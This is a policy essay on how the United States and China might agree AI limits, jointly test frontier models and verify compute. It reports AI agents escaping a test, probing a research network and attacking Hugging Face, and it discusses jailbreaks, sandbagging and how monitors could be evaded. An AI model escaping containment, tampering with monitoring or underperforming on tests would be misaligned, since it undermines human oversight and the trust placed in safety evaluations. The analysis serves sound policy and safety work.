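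The two governments' positions are closer on biological and chemical weapons than on cyberattacks. The American testing centre's mandate names biosecurity and chemical weapons, although Trump's classified test covers only cyber capabilities. China's TC260 worries that people could use AI to obtain the knowledge behind such weapons. According to Li Yan's *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026), Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Li directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva*, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discussed biological and cyber risks from AI as concerns the two countries share. Edelman has seven years' experience of unofficial talks on the subject.

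The United States and China have both joined the conventions that ban these weapons, though each has at times questioned the other's compliance. But both also want AI that helps design drugs and vaccines, which requires much of the same knowledge of biology as designing the weapons.

The narrowest rule would therefore restrict access. Each government would require companies to block detailed help with making or spreading the agents that the conventions ban, and companies could exempt researchers whose identity and work they had checked. Companies with closed models could comply fairly easily. A Chinese company that releases its weights could block this help on its own website, but anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the block. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raises this concern about both biological and cyber capabilities.

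To close that gap, the governments would need a second rule against publishing the weights of models that gave serious help. It is hard to tell how many Chinese models this would affect, because AISI's July estimate covers only cyber tasks. Developers could also leave the most dangerous research out of the training data. But they would have to agree on which papers to exclude, and the list could help a terrorist find that research.

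### Autonomous cyberattack

An autonomous attack needs nobody to direct each step, so a small group could attack far more targets than its members could handle themselves. Both governments fear this, but each prefers to talk about the other's models. China's security minister named American models, while Bessent said on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese ones (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He was wrong, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

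Both governments also want AI with dangerous cyber abilities for themselves. Their defenders need to find flaws to repair them, and their intelligence services break into foreign networks. One of those services, the NSA, decides which American models have dangerous cyber abilities. Neither government is likely to give up training or possessing such models.

A rule on use could be much narrower. Each government would forbid companies to let their agents enter other people's computers without permission, even during tests, and would require them to stop any agent that did. A person who breaks into a computer is usually committing a crime already, but the rule would also make companies responsible for agents that nobody had told to attack. It would have covered OpenAI's test, while ordinary security testing could continue because the computer's owner agrees to it. Both governments might sign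 the rule because it would not affect their own hackers, but that exemption would leave much of the danger in place.

A more ambitious version would also put hospitals and nuclear command systems off limits to AI agents run by governments. But an agent that enters a network to spy can often damage it too, so the victim would have trouble telling whether the other government had broken the rule or was preparing to do something worse.

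### Loss of human control

The Hugging Face attack showed the harm that can follow when a company loses control of its agents. Xi called for human control of AI at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen in November. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's September remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. American officials talk about human control less, but Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

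No government wants an AI that it cannot control. In remarks broadcast by CCTV News, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, compared this shared interest to the Cold War, when he said the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one. The comparison leaves out that companies in both countries want agents that work for hours without asking permission. The less often people check on an agent, the longer it can misbehave before anyone notices.

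Rules about customers would do little here, because OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A limit would have to apply while a company is training or testing a model on its own computers. The narrowest limit would require the company to stop a run if agents left their permitted environment or tampered with monitoring, and to restart only after fixing the fault. Under that rule, OpenAI's staff would have had to stop their test in June, when they found agents probing the company's research network.

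This rule might be acceptable to Trump because it doesn't limit how capable a model can be. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". By November he had told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. Stopping one test for a few days or weeks would cost far less than that. The rule's main weakness is that someone has to notice the escape, so a model that hid its actions well enough would not trigger it.

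### Nuclear weapons and the statement of 2024

A machine that misread radar data and launched missiles could start a nuclear war before anyone found the mistake. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese report, notes that the Chinese government's summary repeated the position on human control. Nuclear decisions had apparently not come up in the Geneva talks that May.

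The statement limits the use of military AI but leaves both countries free to train and possess any military AI. Its one clear limit on use covers only the final decision. Either country could have AI interpret satellite images, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving the president a few minutes to accept or reject it. A person would still make the decision, but would depend heavily on AI for the facts. The promise to develop military AI prudently is so vague that it would be hard to show that either side had broken it.

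### The Shenzhen understanding

The November 2026 understanding is broader but much less well documented. Bessent described it to CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met, and his wording changed as he spoke. As quoted in The Straits Times, he first said that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then ruled out letting SI act on its own in "major military actions". Finally, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

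Taken literally, a rule on "any military decisions" would cover software that assigns lorries to supply routes. A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" would still allow it in smaller ones. A rule that covered only the launch of an operation would allow a general to start one and then let software choose every target.

Neither government has explained what counts as "major", as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out. Even a small action, such as one drone firing on one patrol boat in the South China Sea, could start a crisis, as the collision of two aircraft near Hainan did in 2001. A swarm of drones could also carry out hundreds of attacks, none of them major on its own.

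"Involved" is just as unclear, because it would cover even an officer who approves whatever the software proposes. In September CNN reported, and CCTV News later retold, that US forces had prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as nuclear material. The analyst had relied on a chatbot, and an officer discovered this only moments before the operation was due to begin. Someone prevented the mistake by checking where the report came from, but people would have been involved even if the boarding had gone ahead.

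The definitions matter because the American armed forces, like China's, want to rely more on AI. Earlier in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a strategy for making the military "AI-first". On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would protect human judgment and accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed them. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide which actions the rule should cover.

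### What China has confirmed

China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate "to guard against safety risks" of AI and always keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) gives the same account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) has "security risks", which would suit a military promise better, but the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

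No written statement issued after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA. The Epoch Times asked the White House about it but had received no answer by the time it published.

Xi may have agreed to more than his government wanted to publish, perhaps because it was reluctant to announce a limit on its armed forces. Or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a promise about the military. A misunderstanding is plausible because Xi had used almost the same phrase in September, when neither government announced any such promise. But Bessent was beside Trump at the start of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so he was well placed to know what Xi said.

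That same afternoon, the presidents and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and all three governments published similar versions, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The declaration could easily have included the 2024 sentence on human control, but press reports mention no clause on AI. Including that sentence might not have achieved much. The declaration sets no date for its promised talks on nuclear risks, and Putin said it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

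The narrowest joint rule would start from the 2024 sentence and allow only a person to decide to use nuclear weapons. For other military action, the negotiators could name the targets instead of using the word "major". A commander with the authority to refuse would have to approve any attack on the other country's forces or territory. Automatic defences against incoming missiles would need an exception, because nobody could approve each shot in time.

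### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists proposed a set of limits in March 2024, in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. Hinton signed their statement, as did Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both also won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Under their proposal, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help;
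- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

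The words "be able to" make some of these lines very strict. A company could cross the line on cyberattacks by training a capable enough model, even if it never released the model and used it only to repair software. Neither government is likely to agree to that line while its own agencies want such models. The line on weapons is closer to what both governments already say. The line on self-improvement would still let AI do most of the work on its own successor, as long as people approved and helped. None of the lines covers a military commander's use of AI to choose targets.

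Some Chinese policy advisers support the idea of red lines. Li Yan recommends drawing them around "high-risk behaviour" but does not say which behaviour qualifies. Li also argues that no country will pause alone, because each fears losing the initiative.

The usual objection is that most dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both harmful and legitimate uses. This applies to chemistry as well as hacking, since a chemist needs to know how a poison works to neutralise it. A ban would hurt legitimate users, and adding enough exceptions to protect them might leave it unable to stop anyone else.

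One answer is to restrict particular tasks or users and leave the general ability alone. This works fairly well for weapons, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to spread a nerve agent over a city, and companies can check those who do. It works less well for hacking, where legitimate and criminal requests often look the same. It hardly works at all for open-weight models, whose developers cannot choose their users. A rule against models that deceive testers would block few legitimate uses, because hardly anyone needs such a model outside an experiment, but the deception is difficult to catch.

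The table lists the narrowest rules that both governments might sign. None limits the release of model weights, a restriction that would fall mostly on China.

| Capability | Does either government want it? | Narrowest rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Officially no, but both want AI for medicine | Companies block detailed help with banned agents, except for researchers they have checked | Access |
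| Autonomous cyberattack | Yes, both | Companies keep their agents out of other people's computers unless the owner agrees | Use |
| Loss of human control | No, but both countries' companies want agents that work alone | Companies stop a run when agents escape or tamper with monitoring, and fix the fault before restarting | Training and possession |
| AI in military decisions | Not to launch nuclear weapons, but yes for faster operations | A person decides on any use of nuclear weapons and any attack on the other country's forces or territory | Use |

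## What joint testing would require

When a company promises to block help with nerve agents, someone has to test the block to know whether it works. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. Gilad Abiri writes in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

Joint testing would require more than an exchange of best practices, which could consist of each side giving a presentation. Both governments would have to accept the results of a shared procedure. They could first agree on a method, then apply it separately to their own models, exchange the results, and finally test each other's models. Each step requires more agreement than the last and reveals more to a rival.

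### Agreeing on a method

The American testing centre, called CAISI until the autumn of 2026, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which used different tests, put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that it does not publish, so developers could hardly have prepared for those. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro answered 90 per cent correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96 per cent. On CAISI's private programming test, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent.

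Small details of procedure also affect test scores. Z.ai recommends a short prompt that specifies how its GLM-5.2 model should lay out its answers. Without it, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The negotiators would first have to choose the tasks. One candidate is ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI uses ExploitBench, and Z.ai published a score on it for its newer model, GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But even a shared test can produce different scores for the same model. In July 2026 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent in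 one report and, with its British counterpart AISI, 24 per cent in another two weeks later, and CAISI did not explain the difference.

The negotiators would also have to limit how much effort a tester may spend, since an agent usually gets further if it can try for longer. CAISI stops each ExploitBench task after 300 messages. A criminal might continue until the money ran out, so a low limit would understate the danger.

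Testers would also have to decide which safeguards to leave in place. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without outer safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests, but with the refusals that developers had trained into them. It also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The right choice depends on the rule being enforced. To enforce a limit on access, testers would need to examine the safeguards that customers encounter. They would need to know what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards if the rule limits the publishing of weights.

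The result of a joint test could depend entirely on how the pass mark is defined. CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI also used for GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, or 53 per cent of the way, and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Kimi K3 would therefore exceed a 50 per cent threshold based on average steps but fall far short of one based on completed attacks.

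TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the first half of the steps takes less than half the work. Counting completed attacks is probably better than counting steps, although an intruder who gets only halfway can still do damage.

Agreeing on all this would reveal little as long as the officials discussed only public tests. The risky subject is elicitation, the craft of getting a model's best performance out of it, because a tester who explained how to raise a model's hacking score would also be explaining how to make the model hack better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the instruction to "think step by step" as an example of elicitation. It improved models' performance on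 many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products.

### What each country's testers look for

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. CAISI also found four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in the DeepSeek models' answers as in the American models'.

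CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 focused more on dangerous capabilities. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and in how much detail, so the result does not show whether the answers were correct.

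The closest existing example of what Bessent describes is the joint test that same month of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by two governments. Kimi K3 gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

Chinese researchers run similar tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, places models in green, yellow and red zones, where yellow is an early warning and red is an unacceptable risk. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven kinds of risk and put no model in the red zone. All the models were in the green zone for cyberattacks.

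In February, a new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of eight Chinese and five American models, and expanded the laboratory's simulated cyberattacks to 32 environments. In separate hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and medium ones but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own errors. By July, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack. Governments that relied on a test result for even half a year could be badly out of date.

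Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers for cyber, biological and chemical risks and loss of control. It published its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Its risk index reflects both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 50 per cent for loss of control. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of the models refused to answer more than 80 per cent of the questions.

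The table compares what each tester has scored as a risk.

| Risk | CAISI, in Chinese models | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Refusals | Knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and refusals | Knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and refusals |
| Chemical weapons | No | Knowledge and refusals | Knowledge and refusals |
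| Loss of control | No | Deception, self-copying and unsupervised AI research | Honesty, as a warning sign |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| Communist Party narratives | Yes | No | No |

Only the American testers here scored political content. In China, the content tests that regulators expect of chatbots cover it, and the two frontier-risk programmes leave it out. A joint procedure could leave it out too.

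All three have tested cyber abilities and biology. CAISI's and Concordia's findings also agree on a point where national bias might have led to different results. CAISI found that American models resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's. Concordia, a group based partly in Beijing, found that only the GPT and Claude families, both American, consistently resisted them well. The two used different jailbreaks and published within months of each other.

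The Americans could learn most from Chinese testers about loss of control. CAISI does not score it in its published reports on Chinese models, although the year's best-known incident involved American AI agents that escaped a test.

### Parallel tests

Once the two governments agreed on a method, each could apply it to its own country's models without handing them over or admitting foreign inspectors. It would make sense to start with a model that both can download, because if two laboratories get different scores from identical weights, the difference must come from chance or procedure. CAISI already makes a similar check. It reproduced two of the results that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2 to rule out errors in its own set-up.

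Other governments have some practice at joint testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot exercise using testing software from two members, Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Moonshot), according to Bucknall and colleagues. China was not among the ten founding members when the network first met in November 2024. American and Chinese testers would therefore need either an invitation for China to join the network or an arrangement of their own.

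The software should not be an obstacle. Bucknall and colleagues think countries can probably share general tools such as Inspect and Moonshot without exposing national secrets. CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect.

Singapore might also be a convenient host. The steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety research with a chapter on testing and deployment, includes Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China alongside Western scientists and a Singaporean official. These experts speak for themselves, but they have already agreed on much of the vocabulary that government testers would need.

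The governments would find it harder to agree on which models to include. Testing only released models would be easy, but it would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Testing models before release could cause delays that companies may not want. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, which suggests that even a Chinese company that publishes its weights can accept a short delay.

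China would also have to decide who does the testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the tests, while the CAC has the authority over companies.

### When two honest laboratories disagree

Suppose the governments restrict any model that completes The Last Ones in at least half its attempts. An American and a Chinese laboratory each run the same model ten times, and the Americans count six completed attacks while the Chinese count three. The laboratories disagree about whether the restriction applies, and each may suspect the other of cheating.

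Chance alone could explain the difference. A model's output is partly random, so it may take a different route through the network each time. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives roughly the range of true success rates that fit a result. For an observed success rate p over n attempts, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, has its centre at (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) and extends z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) to each side, with z = 1.96. The interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent for three successes in ten, and from about 31 to 83 per cent for six in ten. Both intervals include the 50 per cent threshold, so neither laboratory has shown whether the model is above or below it.

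More attempts narrow the intervals:

| Attempts | Interval if 30% succeed | Interval if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 40 | 18–45% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% |
| 400 | 26–35% | 55–65% |

If the laboratories still reported 30 and 60 per cent after 100 attempts each, luck would be a poor explanation for the gap. They would need to check whether their settings or the models they tested differed.

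More attempts also make two laboratories less likely to reach opposite verdicts. If a model's true success rate is 60 per cent, they will disagree about 28 per cent of the time when each runs the test ten times, and about 3 per cent of the time when each runs it 100 times. But if the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, they will disagree about half the time however often they run the test.

Published results are already this uncertain. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the best American models completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. The interval for seven successes is 40 to 89 per cent, so even that result does not establish a true success rate above half. Kimi K3 succeeded once, which gives an interval of 2 to 40 per cent and places its true rate below half.

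Cost is a weak reason to stop at ten attempts. AISI estimated that a long run with the older Anthropic models cost about $85, and at that price 100 attempts would cost about $8,500. But 100 attacks on one simulated network measure only how well the model attacks that network, which, unlike most real ones, was deliberately built with a way in.

The agreement would therefore have to state what happens when the interval straddles the threshold. If a restriction applied only when the whole interval lay above 50 per cent, a model with seven successes in ten would escape it. If it applied unless the whole interval lay below 50 per cent, a model with three successes in ten would be restricted until its developer paid for enough further attempts to bring the interval below that level. Developers would have a reason to test thoroughly under the second, stricter rule, but as little as possible under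 the first.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, has already endorsed some of this caution for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, argues that the scores that trigger action should be lower for these models than for closed ones. It also cites a United Nations scientific panel's view that shared thresholds are urgently needed. But lower triggers for open weights would mainly affect Chinese companies, so Beijing may like the idea less if Washington proposes it.

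### Exchanging results

A government could share anything from a one-line verdict, such as "below the threshold", to a full record of what the model did. The verdict alone protects secrets but gives the other government no way to judge the test. A full record could show which flaws the model found and which jailbreaks worked, and an attacker could use both. A reasonable compromise would be to share the score, the number of attempts, the effort limit and the safeguard settings. CAISI already publishes most of this about Chinese models.

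Even the test score of an unreleased model is valuable intelligence. A rival could learn from it how far a laboratory had got and perhaps when to expect a new product. Kyle Chan of Brookings has proposed that the two governments begin sharing information on incidents selectively, starting with cases that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They could likewise start exchanging test results with scores for released models.

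Joint testing would also require rules about publicizing results. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it was clear from the report that "American AI dominates". A Chinese laboratory would be reluctant to send its worst results to a government that might announce them in the same way.

A low score can also be misleading. Testers usually worry that a developer has trained its model on the questions to raise its score, but a developer facing restrictions for a high score could instead train its model to fail questions it knows are coming. A model may also underperform without being told to. Shanghai AI Laboratory treats this behaviour, known as sandbagging, as a risk in its own right.

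Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings event in October that the two countries hold technical exchanges on these problems, including how to test a system that behaves differently once it recognises a test. He also asked how to build test environments that will contain a model, a problem OpenAI faced in July. Specialists could discuss such questions without revealing any model's score.

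Some of the exchange already happens through ordinary publication. Liu and colleagues reported that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. American developers can use that finding without a diplomatic channel.

### Testing each other's models

American and Chinese testers already test each other's models, but on unequal terms. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where it could repeat a test as often as it liked without Z.ai seeing the questions. Liu and colleagues tested American models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. Chinese testers who use such models through public services encounter the companies' safeguards, so they may underestimate what the models can do.

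To test on equal terms, Chinese specialists would need access like CAISI's to model versions without the outer safeguards. American companies would fear distillation, and an honest test might closely resemble it. The British-American team allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts could use a billion. According to The Straits Times, the American agencies' accusation of distillation concerned "billions of tokens". A company therefore could not distinguish testing from distillation by counting tokens, although much of a test's total may be text the model reads rather than writes, and hacking records would be narrow training data.

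An American company could reduce the risk by running the test itself while Chinese specialists watched, or by releasing only the scores. The Chinese side would then have to reveal its test questions to the company and trust that the company was testing the real model. Giving the Chinese testers the model's weights would solve both problems, but the company would permanently lose control of its most valuable asset. Any American government is unlikely to allow that for an unreleased frontier model.

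Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. They also warn that joint exercises can give each side privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, and that an insider could compromise either.

A third country could run the tests instead. AISI has the most relevant experience, since it tests both American and Chinese models, but it works so closely with CAISI that Beijing might not accept it as neutral. Singapore might be more acceptable, although both governments would still have to trust it with secrets.

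### Whether testing teaches the capability

The main objection to joint testing is that a good test of a dangerous ability also helps people build that ability. A developer who wants a better hacking model needs a way to measure progress, and the test provides one. Bucknall and colleagues take this objection seriously. They compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate and judge shared protocols and research on verification to be easier than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge in writing, while evaluations can expose elicitation techniques and sensitive information about weapons or networks.

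Their ranking still seems right for secret tests, but developments since April 2025 suggest it is too pessimistic about public ones. CAISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have all used Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, without any agreement between their governments. Using ExploitBench reveals little sensitive information, since its flaws are already known and the model receives the patch for each one. Chinese developers can already measure their progress in hacking with public tests.

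In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. Much about testing can be shared in the same way. A government can explain how many attempts it makes, how it contains agents and how it detects sandbagging without revealing its private questions or its best elicitation techniques.

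The United States would have more to lose than China by sharing those, as long as its models were better. In *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026), Bessent credits the American lead with making the talks possible. That lead also gives American testers more to hide. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, the benchmark gap had shrunk to about 3 per cent by October. If that is right, American testers have less to teach China, though CAISI's private tests have shown larger gaps than public tests have.

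James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right model at this stage. He said at the Brookings event that the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he would start with standards and guidelines. Parallel tests on public benchmarks would fit his advice and produce some of the missing data.

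The objection is strongest for biology, because a reader can learn which step matters from a question about why a dangerous experiment keeps failing. CAISI keeps its biology questions private whether it is testing American or Chinese models. The two governments could exchange the results of such tests without sharing the questions, but each would then have to trust a test it had never seen.

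## How a joint restriction could be checked and kept

A test result covers only the model that the testers receive. A government could submit a weak model and keep a stronger one in a secret data centre. Before either country gives up something valuable, it will want a way to catch the other cheating, which arms-control specialists call verification. It will also want the other to lose more than it gains by cheating. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice-President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, in an answer quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring data centres.

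### Why specialists count chips

Most verification proposals start with computing power, or compute, because it comes from physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the compute used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because they are easy to copy.

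Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second in a number format common in training. If 1,000 H100s run at 40 per cent of that speed for a month, they do about 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors who know how many chips a company has can therefore work out the largest model it could have trained.

Inspectors cannot work out what the model can do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model to help society takes the same hardware as training one for crime. The two runs differ at most in their code and data. A model's abilities also depend on the tools and prompts its users give it.

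### From the factory to the training run

Much of the later work builds on Shavit's paper. He wanted inspectors to be able to confirm, without seeing a company's data or model, that it had not carried out a forbidden training run.

His system begins with a record of who owns each chip. Only a few companies would have to report, because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

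Each government would then declare its data centres and the chips in them. Export controls would make this awkward for China, because a company that had obtained American chips illegally would have good reason not to report them. The United States might have to promise not to prosecute anyone on the basis of a declaration. China would also have to report what its own chip factories produce.

Next, inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if the host allowed access. But a correct count does not show what the chips are computing, so Shavit proposed a further check:

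1. From time to time, software built into each chip records a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the company has to match each snapshot to a transcript.
4. The two sides repeat parts of the training on computers they both trust, to see whether the transcript really produces that snapshot.

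A snapshot without a matching transcript would be evidence of a secret run. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1 per cent of the declared chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1 per cent had taken part, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

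Shavit acknowledged that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features and that small training runs would escape detection. His system also does nothing to stop people from copying a forbidden model's weights once it has been trained, and copying leaves no trace for the inspectors.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

A monitor built into a chip is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker. Beijing would have to believe that Nvidia had not hidden a back door for American intelligence, and Washington would worry about the same thing in Chinese chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks.

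*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines on-chip monitoring with five other layers of verification. Two use external devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and external devices until research advances substantially.

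*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how to check AI computing even though there is no chip that both sides trust. Network taps would record what a data centre did. Each side would then bring its own trusted computers to repeat samples of the work and compare the answers. The equipment could go into existing data centres, so the two countries would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

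The best recent test of a sensor is encouraging, though small. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the chip idling and running a trained model, then had a program flag anything that looked different from those recordings. The program caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

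It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although inspectors could filter out most of them by looking for alarms on several chips at once. Kimpson used a model far smaller than a frontier one and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The method also depends on a recording of the permitted work, and if the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

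### Finding what nobody declared

None of these devices helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can find large ones by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

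Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. Some proposed rules apply to far smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. By the calculation above, 1,000 H100s could break that ban in about a month, in a building that a satellite would probably miss.

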